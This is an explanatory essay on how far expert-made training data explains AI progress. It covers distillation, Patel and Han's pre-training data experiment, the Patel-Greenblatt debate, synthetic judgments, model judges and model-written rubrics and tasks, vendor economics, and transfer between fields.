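A rival's success in copying a leading model by training on its answers doesn't show that data put the leader ahead. If a lab improves its model purely by using more compute or a better architecture, the model's answers improve, and a rival that trains on them benefits from the compute and architecture without access to either. The copied answers also aren't the experts' own work, because they come from a model that learned from much else besides experts.

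Training methods also spread between labs, as researchers gossip and change employers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. By its measure, the catch-up time has halved with each era of models, and open models took five to six months to match the first closed models that were reliable at agentic work such as coding.

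An apparent test of how much Chinese labs depend on copying came in the late summer of 2026, when American labs strengthened their defenses against distillation. For about two months, Chinese labs released only light versions of their models. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on the intelligence index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), treats the release as a counterexample to the view of some observers, who had taken the two quiet months as proof that Chinese labs couldn't advance without copying.

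This is weak evidence, because Moonshot could have collected all the answers it needed before the defenses went up. The company credits a new architecture for its earlier Kimi K3. For K3.1 Pro, it reports using substantially more RL compute across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot has an obvious interest in denying that it copied. Still, someone or something had to create those tasks, and some Chinese labs buy expert data from American vendors. If labs caught up by buying the same data as the leaders, that would be good evidence that expert data matters, but Patel doesn't make that argument.

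### An experiment on pre-training text

Patel later tested part of his view with Jerry Han, a college student. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the latest was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

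The 2019 text, OpenWebText, contains about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text, UltraFineWeb, is a selection from a far larger web crawl. By then, developers could filter pages with a classifier trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

Patel and Han trained small models from scratch on combinations of these recipes and texts, using five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 operations. (Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about two million times the largest budget.) They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the models had learned from different texts and comparing how well they predicted text would have been unfair. They then calculated by what factor a newer recipe or text reduced the compute needed to reach an older one's score.

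| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both, if the two gains multiplied | 44-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Both, as measured | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

The last two rows differ because Patel and Han measured the combined gain directly instead of multiplying the separate gains, as they explain in a footnote. They compared the 2019 recipe and text with the 2025 recipe and text, and the newer pair needed about one-fifteenth of the compute. The gains therefore overlap, and a lab with the better text benefits less from the better recipe than a lab with the older text would.

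Patel and Han nonetheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each text accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both findings can be true, since a point on a test doesn't always correspond to the same amount of compute. But the 88% figure comes from training only one model for each combination of recipe and text, at about a third of the largest budget.

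Because the gains overlap, the text's share of the credit depends on which gain is counted first. If the text gets credit for its full 12-fold gain, the recipe adds only a further 1.25-fold. If the recipe gets credit for its full 3.7-fold gain, the text adds about fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into added ones, the text accounts for between 52% and 92% of the joint gain, which is a majority throughout the range but only a slight one at the lower end.

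Anson Ho and colleagues earlier estimated the yearly gain at about threefold, with a range from 1.5 to 64, so the experiment's 1.57 is barely inside the range. Threefold yearly growth compounds to 729-fold over six years, while the experiment found 15-fold. If the earlier estimate is right, a factor of almost 50 remains unexplained.

Some of the missing gain may come from methods that work best in large training runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to such methods. Epoch AI describes one comparison from that research in which the advantage of a modern transformer over an older type of network grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold. Patel and Han's models were too small to show much of this effect. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which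 have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text and would otherwise have to train on the same good text dozens of times. Both effects would make data's share of progress smaller at the frontier.

Paid experts contributed almost nothing to the 12-fold gain. Most of the texts are selections from the same web crawl, and Patel and Han say they didn't investigate data made by experts. They also left out post-training, where experts do most of their work.

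The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText, which seems to count against professional writing. Patel and Han think the benchmarks, which consist of general English questions, barely reflected the value of such material. A test of professional work might have ranked the texts differently.

### Greenblatt's reply

Patel and Greenblatt debated the question in August 2026, in the episode *Ryan Greenblatt* of Patel's podcast. Greenblatt later estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on data points that experts make or label at about $100 million a year. The estimate is a judgment, but some of his reasons for it can be checked.

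On the podcast, he guessed that labs spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Vendors' revenue suggests that labs spent 4 to 19 times as much on research compute as on data in 2025, so his guess is a little high but close.

He also thinks spending on expert data isn't growing very fast. Spending on vendors such as Mercor does seem to be growing fast, but expert data's share of the labs' budgets doesn't seem to be growing.

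Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. This is a fair warning against judging an input's importance by its cost. But Greenblatt isn't proposing to cut expert data to zero. A lab pays an average of $165 an hour for a Mercor expert, so $100 million a year still buys about 600,000 hours, or 300 people working full time.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on expert data instead of $1 billion, and the formula with compute and expert input describes the yearly pace of progress. The effect of the cut then depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

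| Elasticity | Slowdown if experts' cost share was 5% | Slowdown if it was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 30% |
| 1 | 11% | 21% |
| 2 | 7% | 13% |

Greenblatt's 25% therefore holds if the elasticity is one or higher, but is too optimistic if it is 0.5. The fixed sum also becomes a larger proportional cut as budgets grow. With an elasticity of one and a 10% share, the slowdown rises from 21% to 26% if the lab would otherwise have spent $2 billion.

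Greenblatt's most useful point is that making data, such as a practice task written by a lawyer, differs from doing research about data, such as finding that one way of filtering web pages produces better models than another. That research needs plenty of compute but hardly any knowledge of law. Greenblatt counts the progress from OpenWebText to later collections such as FineWeb as research. Nearly all of the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found is of this kind, so their experiment supports Greenblatt at least as much as it supports Patel.

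The distinction is harder to apply in post-training. If a lab learns to write good rubrics by commissioning 20 bad sets, the lesson counts as research, but the lab learned it by paying experts. As a sign of what expert data is worth, Patel cited a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. But Google may have wanted Mechanize's knowledge of how to build RL environments more than any expert's knowledge of a profession.

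Of these reasons, AI's own part in the work is the hardest for outsiders to check. Greenblatt thinks RL environments are much better than in 2024 mainly because labs know better what to build and use huge amounts of AI labor to build it. Rising vendor revenue shows that AI hasn't replaced the experts outright, but AI could still be doing a growing share of the work on each task. One researcher described useless AI-built website copies to Barber and Denain, which suggests that AI labor was still limited around the start of 2026.

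Greenblatt was more cautious about AI labor in 2025, when he judged in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. He also expected better environments had driven a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025. So he and Patel agree that environments matter but disagree about what improved them.

Greenblatt has two further reasons. First, he thinks most labeling takes decent general judgment more than expertise the models lack. Second, he suggests that skills carry over, since models keep improving at mathematics even though Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiring many mathematicians to label data.

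People disagree partly because they are considering different amounts of data. Patel argues that improving GPT-3.5's coding in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. Greenblatt argues that removing the last two doublings of expert data, leaving a quarter of it, wouldn't make a huge difference. Both can be right if the early data helped much more than the data labs added later.

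### Experiments that vary the human contribution

Training experiments can test the effect of expert data more directly than budgets can. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, which shows that a small amount of human data can improve a model a lot. But the contractors who supplied the data weren't specialists, and contractors also judged the results, so this is weak evidence about the effect of data from lawyers or physicists.

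The medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues addresses the question more directly. Physicians' rubrics worked much better than a judge with no rubric, but so did rubrics that a model had written from a reference answer. So in this case, the criteria didn't have to come from a physician. A harder task, or a model that already knew more medicine, might give a different result.

On the podcast, Greenblatt proposed a larger test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 would build two post-training processes. The first would use today's methods, internet text and a tiny number of experts. The second would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well.

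That comparison changes both the methods and the number of experts at once, so it couldn't measure the effect of either. A lab would also need to try today's methods with many experts and the 2024 methods with few, much as Patel and Han combined old and new recipes with old and new text. Even then, Mythos 5 has presumably been trained on expert data, so using it would introduce some of that knowledge into the process meant to do without it. To leave the experts out completely, the lab would have to start with a model that had never been trained on their data.

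## Can models and automatic checks replace expert work?

Models and automatic checks have taken over much of the routine work of experts, such as comparing and grading answers and drafting rubrics. They are worse at deciding what a good answer must contain, unless they can work from something a person supplied, such as an answer, a choice or a document. They are so cheap that developers may prefer them even where experts would do better.

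### What the same money buys

The price difference is easiest to see for preference judgments. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal sums on human and synthetic judgments and trained small open models on each. They priced a human judgment at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. For each synthetic judgment, a small model invented a conversation and wrote two replies, and a larger model chose between them by majority vote over 32 comparisons. This cost about 1 cent per pair for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries of Reddit-style posts. So $1,000 buys 769 human judgments, or about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness.

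The models learned to imitate the preferred replies and then to favor them over the rejected ones. For each of 2,048 test prompts, another model compared the trained model's answer with a reference answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data.

| Model and task | Win rate with synthetic data | Win rate with human data |
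|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, helpfulness | 88%, falling to 79% at $1,000 | below the synthetic peak, even at $13,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 72% at best, for $1,000 or less | near zero up to $1,000; 59% at $13,000 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, summaries | above 53% within a few hundred dollars | 28% at $1,000; 53% at $15,600 |

Qwen won 41% of its summary comparisons before this training, so small amounts of human data made it worse. Synthetic data stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars, perhaps because it all came from one small generator and one judge. Human data kept improving the models, and on helpfulness it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but only at $13,000. Splitting the money between the two kinds of data generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

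The human data came from crowdworkers, Reddit users and annotators who followed written guidelines, not from highly paid specialists, and its quality varied a lot. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models less helpful. A lab pays $165 an hour for an average Mercor expert, so ten minutes spent comparing two answers would cost $27.50, the price of about 2,700 synthetic pairs. Expert judgments could be worth that much where models judge badly, but the experiment didn't test this.

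Using a model as the final judge may also favor models trained on other models' preferences. The team could check this only on a small scale. Two of the authors marked 50 comparisons per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

Anthropic was an early user of synthetic judgments. In its Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, a model chose the less harmful of two answers by consulting a written list of principles. People still judged which answers were more helpful. For harmlessness, they wrote the principles instead of comparing thousands of answers.

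### Tests and proof checkers

When a program can check the result, nobody needs to grade the model's attempts. OpenAI's o1 learned from math and coding problems with checkable answers, and in January 2025 DeepSeek described a similar method in detail in its DeepSeek-R1 paper. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without demonstrations, using rewards based on simple rules such as checking the final answer to a math problem. Its accuracy on a single attempt at a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

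R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek began training R1 with several thousand demonstrations that people had helped clean up. Experts had also written many of the problems and answers used in training, usually for students rather than for DeepSeek. Automatic checking replaces the work of grading answers, but someone still has to supply problems whose answers a program can check.

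In software, someone also has to write good tests. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a project's tests while some make better engineering trade-offs, which the tests don't measure. For example, a program that passes may still be hard to maintain. Experienced engineers can recognize better trade-offs in the code, and a lab that wants its model to learn to make them has to pay engineers to judge the code or write criteria for judging it.

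Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, because they verify every step of a formal proof. But they don't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone mistakenly asks for a proof about all numbers larger than 5 and smaller than 3, the checker will accept a trivial proof, since no such numbers exist. The expert still has to choose the statement and make sure it is the intended one.

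Programs can also generate the problems. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes RL on puzzles generated by fixed rules, so the answers were known in advance. The training improved performance on every real-world test of combining facts from several sources. Training on real questions like those in the test still worked better, but such questions are expensive to collect.

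### Model judges

When no program can mark the answers, having a model apply the expert's rubric saves a lot of labor. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on about 320 prompts, with an average of 7.4 expert criteria each. Over 50 training steps, the model made 12,800 attempts, which required about 95,000 checks against the criteria. Using a model to do this marking cost about $12. If a professional at $165 an hour took one minute per attempt, the same marking would cost about $35,000 and take more than five weeks of full-time work.

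Several studies find that good model judges agree with professionals about as well as professionals agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two markers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. *PRBench* tested judges on 101 tasks in law and finance. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three financial analysts with about ten years' experience marked the same 4,052 items from research reports.

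| Test | Judge and expert (kappa) | Two experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *PRBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| *FinResearchBench II*, average of three judges | 0.69 | 0.62 |

A model can match expert graders more easily when the experts disagree with each other. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. The markers had a sample solution but no scheme for awarding points.

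Experts can agree much more closely when the criteria are precise, and model judges are then less reliable than the experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), human graders' scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert's. A model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.20 without the rubric and 0.63 with it. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) likewise found excellent agreement among lawyers and weaker agreement between lawyers and models. The models were too lenient because they confused similar legal concepts.

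A rubric can also miss quality that professionals recognize. Nagl describes an experiment with legal answers written at three levels of quality. Attorneys' direct comparisons of the answers matched the intended order more closely than rubric scores did. The experiment appears to be *JudgmentBench* (2026), which the data vendor Snorkel AI and the legal software company Harvey supported.

Nagl concludes that a model judge can assist an examiner but shouldn't replace one when a student's grade depends on the result. One reason is that no study had tested how model judges treat a defensible solution that differs from the expected one. This problem could be worse in RL than in an exam, because a student can appeal a low mark for an original argument, but a low reward teaches a model to stop making that argument.

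### Rubrics written by models

Writing a rubric is harder to automate than applying one. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and asked judging models which answer in each pair people had preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time. People also wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
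|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

One prompt asked how much a person would have saved with "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required pointing out the missing rate and asking for it. The model-written rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so an answer that made up a rate of 3% scored higher than one that asked a sensible question. Rubrics written with models, using five different methods, covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria.

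Using more computing to generate additional rubrics did not help Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy stayed at about 57%. Giving it eight criteria from the human rubrics instead of two, however, raised its accuracy from 75% to 85%. The gap between the model's rubrics and the human ones would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that tend to fool judges, including some in which the worse answer was longer or more confident. But hard cases matter in RL, because training pushes a model toward whatever its judge overrates.

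A bad rubric can make a model judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another test of judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

These results seem to conflict with the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, in which model-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics. The results probably differ because their model had a reference answer, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the prompt. A good answer contains much of what a rubric should check for, so turning it into criteria is much easier than thinking of them from scratch. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that examples help too, as models wrote health rubrics more like the human ones when they could consult rubrics for similar questions.

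People's choices between answers can serve the same purpose. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model examine about 35,000 pairs of answers, each with one that people had preferred, and propose criteria that would tell the two apart. This produced a reusable bank of criteria, from which the method picks six for each new prompt. On *RubricBench*, the judge's accuracy was 82.8% with these criteria, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human rubrics. On safety questions, its accuracy was 83.8% with these criteria and 92.5% with human rubrics.

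That method still needed people to make the choices, though not to write rubrics. Some of the *RubricBench* pairs come from the same source as the training data. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the bank may still reflect the preferences of that group of annotators.

Asking several models for rubric criteria and keeping those they agree on can weed out irrelevant ones. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two experts rated 99.3% of the criteria produced this way clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. But a rubric made entirely of relevant criteria can still omit one needed to catch a dangerous answer.

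### Tasks written by models

Models can write the whole task, not just the rubric, and some developers already rely on this. *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Chinese finance model, calls expert annotation "prohibitively expensive" for complex reasoning and explains how the training material was generated instead. *ARES* (2026) turns ordinary documents into questions, answers and rubrics in a single pass.

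The hard part is making tasks of the right difficulty. Without automation, a lab would pay people to search for requests that its model fails. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta automated this search in *Autodata* (2026). A model read a court opinion or other public legal document and wrote a question with a weighted rubric. A small model tried the question five times and a much larger one three times. Based on the scores, a judging model either accepted the task or explained how to improve it. If it did the latter, the process repeated. Accepted tasks took about five rounds on average.

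In law, the first drafts were too hard. The small model often scored zero on every attempt, which leaves RL no reward signal to learn from. In computer science, where the source material was research papers, most rejected drafts were too easy. The loop corrected both problems.

Kulikov and colleagues then trained the small model on 2,800 of the legal tasks and tested it on the 500 legal prompts in *PRBench*, which have expert-written rubrics. The small model's score, as judged by GPT-5, rose from 0.280 to 0.441. Training it on the same number of first-draft tasks produced a score of 0.377. The larger model, with about a hundred times as many parameters, scored 0.404 without this training.

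This is strong evidence that models can write useful legal training tasks. But the experiment didn't include tasks written by lawyers, so it can't show how the two compare. The loop also received statistics on how models usually score on *PRBench*, which may have steered it toward tasks that suited the test. Professionals were also involved indirectly, since judges and lawyers had written the source documents.

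In the computer science version, Kulikov and colleagues used another automated process to improve the instructions for creating tasks. The process dropped criteria that subtract points for errors, because they were often applied wrongly and lowered the stronger model's scores. Dropping them made it easier to tell strong and weak models apart, but could make the rubrics worse for training. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubrics with only positive criteria, its answers became more complete but less accurate. An expert would probably object to a medical rubric with no penalty for dangerous advice, but a process based only on scores could remove that penalty.

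### More tasks from each expert hour

Experts can also edit what models draft, which replaces part of their time without removing them. A task that costs $1,000 pays for about six hours of an expert's work. Suppose four of those hours go into writing the solution and rubric, and a model's draft reduces them to half an hour of editing. The task now takes two and a half hours, so each expert hour yields 2.4 times as many tasks. In general,

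gain = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that models speed up and k is how many times faster it becomes. Here s is two thirds and k is 8. Even if the drafting took no time at all, the gain couldn't exceed threefold, because the expert would still spend two hours choosing the problem and checking that the grader works.

The best data on such editing come from medicine. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 health questions, each with two model-written answers. Three physicians said which answer they preferred, and GPT-5.1 used the majority choice to draft a rubric. One physician then suggested corrections and another checked the result. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

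The physicians' work took 632.2 hours at $24 an hour and cost $15,173, or $2.16 per rubric. At $165 an hour, it would have cost about $104,000, or $15 per rubric. The physicians spent a total of only 5.4 minutes on each question. If that includes all three preference judgments and both reviews, each step took about a minute.

Lyu and colleagues also had physicians help condense the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as what to tell someone whose symptoms might be an emergency. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for the original questions and for 16,872 new ones. The table shows the results of RL on a 4-billion-parameter model.

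| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Separate medical reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Written from the principles, with the new questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 |

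On the hard questions, training on the drafts alone produced 90% of the gain from training on the physicians' revised rubrics. It produced about 60% of the gain on HealthBench as a whole and none on the reasoning test. On a test of safety and ethics, the model trained on the drafts did slightly better than the one trained on the revised rubrics. Even the drafts depended on physicians, because GPT-5.1 relied on their choices of the better answer.

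The last row shows the results after a model applied the principles, which physicians had helped write, to more than twice as many new questions. Scores rose again on all three tests. A lab that pays experts by the hour can therefore keep getting training material from work it has already paid for. But the principles are unlikely to cover situations that none of the original questions raised, so new kinds of cases would still need a physician.

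Physicians who edit quickly may approve a fluent draft that they would never have written. Nagl cites research showing a similar effect in graders, who drift toward a mark they have already seen. When people revise rubrics carefully, they tend to make them stricter, as *RUBAS* (2026) found for rubrics about the safety of AI agents, and skimming would lose much of that benefit.

When experts become more productive, a lab can get the same number of tasks from fewer expert hours or more tasks from the same hours. Vendors' growing revenue suggests that labs have so far chosen more tasks, although part of that revenue comes from software.

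Mercor uses AI models heavily. Foody, its chief executive, writes that the company spends "3x as much on inference" (running models) "as on employee salaries." The salary figure almost certainly excludes the experts, who are contractors. They received roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026, and three times that would be $1.2 billion, twice the company's total revenue for the period.

After paying contractors, Mercor had about $204 million left. If it spent all of that on inference and salaries in a three-to-one ratio, it spent about $153 million on inference. So unless Mercor was running at a loss, it spent at least 2.7 times as much on experts as on inference. Foody says the inference makes Mercor's own team better at their jobs. That is evidence that models help manage expert work, not that they have replaced the experts.

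### Records of users at work

Companies with popular products can learn from what their users do. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a coding tool and can build training tasks from its users' data. This data provides realistic problems that no engineer had to invent, and it may show whether programmers kept or deleted the model's code.

Users are less helpful judges when they lack the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. *ClinAlign* used questions from real users who had also said which answer they preferred. Individual physicians agreed with those choices only 60% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A person who has to ask whether two drugs are safe together can't easily judge the answer. The physicians also differed with each other, and all three picked the same answer in only 55% of cases.

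User records can replace much of the work of finding realistic problems, but in a field like medicine they replace little of the work of judging answers. They help more with judging in programming, because many users of coding tools are experts and soon find out whether the code runs. But even these users may not find out for months whether a design was good.

### Distillation from a stronger model

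A developer with a weaker model can skip much of the expert work by training that model on a stronger model's answers. At $15 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs 3 cents, so a million answers cost $30,000. A million demonstrations that each took an expert one hour would cost $165 million.

The stronger model can also mark attempts and write rubrics, as GPT-5.1 did for Lyu and colleagues. Their cost of $2.16 per rubric covers the physicians but not whatever OpenAI spent on making GPT-5.1 good at medicine. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues paid only a cent for a synthetic judgment because other developers had already paid to train the models that wrote and judged the replies.

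Copying therefore leaves the cost of expert data with whoever paid first. If a leading lab buys $1 billion of expert work and its rivals recover half of the benefit from its model's answers, the rivals save a lot of money, but the industry still needed the experts. The leader can't save this way because it has no stronger model to copy. It also has less reason to buy expert data if rivals will catch up before it earns the money back.

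Some of the same techniques could still help a leader. Kulikov and colleagues point out that the strong and weak solvers in their loop can be the same model, if the strong one gets more computing time or extra information, such as the source document. The model could then learn to do unaided what it can already do with help. This replaces expert work only where the help is enough for the model to answer correctly and the judge can recognize a correct answer.

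Trailing labs still buy expert data, even though distillation is cheap. Chinese labs, for example, order it from American vendors. A founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs are more interested in examples to imitate than in RL, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Such examples are what distillation provides most cheaply, so paying vendors for them suggests that the copied answers aren't good enough or don't cover what the labs need.

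Other purchases are harder to replace by copying. A software-engineering environment, like the ones Mercor reportedly sold to Alibaba, contains files, tests and a grader that never appear in a chatbot's answers. A follower that wants to train with RL has to build those or buy them.

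## Does every profession need its own expert data?

Most professions probably need some expert data of their own, though less than they would if a model had to learn each job from nothing. How much less depends on two quantities: the model's sample efficiency, and transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. If a model needs n examples to learn a kind of work from nothing, and training on other work makes a share t of them unnecessary, experts have to write

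examples = kinds of work × n × (1 − t)

Training a model on 1,000 kinds of work with 500 examples each would take 500,000 examples if learning from one kind did not transfer to others, and 50,000 if transfer replaced 90% of them. Doubling sample efficiency would halve either number.

### How much more data models need than people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the factor is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion.

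One objection to this comparison is that billions of years of evolution may have served as pre-training for humans. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters fill terabytes. Three billion DNA letters at two bits each take up only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point. He thinks evolution more likely produced good rules for learning, and that each person still has to do the learning.

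People also learn from what they see and touch. Patel thinks counting this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but he points out that blind and deaf people go without much of it and are just as intelligent. His reply is only partly convincing, because people who lack one of these senses still learn through the others.

People may also get extra practice by replaying experiences in their heads. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, led to an exchange about this. One reply was that someone absorbed in a memory isn't paying attention to the world, so replay replaces new input rather than adding to it.

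The last objection is about size. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and bigger models do learn more from each token. He estimates how far this could go with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that neither can remove. A lab that divides its compute between size and data in the best way ends up with the size term equal to β/α times the data term. The paper's published values are 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so the size term is 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. The data term could then be 1.82 times as large with the same total error, and the lab could cut its data by a factor of

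1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about ten. People seem to be thousands to millions of times more efficient, so he concludes that they must be on a different scaling curve.

The calculation holds the training method fixed, but better methods can also reduce the data needed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the most from a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. They used much stronger regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training text, and combined the predictions of several models. With 200 million tokens, about the number of words in Patel's estimate for a person, their best method matched the usual approach with 5.17 times less data. On mathematical text added later in training, the saving was 17.5-fold, still far less than 50,000-fold.

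Nobody pays experts for most pre-training text, so these ratios don't directly show how much labs spend on experts. Patel's more relevant point is that models need a lot of data to learn new skills even after pre-training, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. He notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with GRPO attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. But the expert writes the task only once, and the repeated attempts use compute rather than more of the expert's time.

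An experiment by the data vendor Surge AI gives a rough idea of how many tasks experts have to write. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulated customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts, with tasks and rubrics written by experts. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks, with 16 attempts at each. After training, the model met every criterion on 36.8% of new tasks from the same company, up from 25.4%. It then matched GPT-5.1 but still failed nearly two thirds of the tasks, even though they all covered one job at one company.

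### The dispute over transfer

Patel's view that each skill takes hundreds of experts implies that learning one skill does little to help a model with others. Greenblatt gives mathematics and cybersecurity as counterexamples, because models keep improving at both without much visible hiring of specialists.

This is good evidence that some fields can do without many experts, but transfer may not be the reason. A program can check a proof or test whether an attack on software works, so models can practice math and security without anyone grading them. A field like consulting has no such check. Outsiders also can't see most of what labs buy from vendors.

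In the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt argues that a model trained in a huge variety of environments, where it has to work out unfamiliar situations and learn from feedback, would be able to learn an engineer's job at the chipmaker TSMC by doing it, even if no TSMC engineer had written any of its training tasks. He sees an early form of this in programming. He thinks a current model can learn a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person does in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

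Patel doubts that quick learning is enough. He says a brilliant recent graduate put in charge of nuclear negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thinks a fast learner with time to practice and talk to people would do a pretty good job, because most fields are fairly shallow. He adds that it is hard to name a field where models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4, even among fields where nobody can grade the work reliably. But labs were buying data in many of those fields over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from transfer between fields and how much from direct training.

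### Experiments with mathematics and puzzles

Researchers can separate the two by training a model in one field and testing it in others. Most have started by training on mathematics, and the effects on performance in other fields are small and inconsistent.

In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 math problems. It gained 3.1 percentage points on math tests but lost 1.8 across all other tests. It got better at programming but worse at questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. A Llama model twice the size gained 6.5 points in math and 1.4 elsewhere after the same training.

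Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with their versions from before RL. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they were trained in and lost 3.2 in others, though the changes in other fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Some of the losses may have little to do with knowledge. A model trained on finance got worse at a medical test with three possible answers per question. But it had scored only about 3% even before that training, and guessing would score about 33%, so it was probably failing to answer in the required format.

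The results of other studies differ in the details. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on math helped with puzzles and often hurt programming. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, math training slightly improved performance in programming and science but made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

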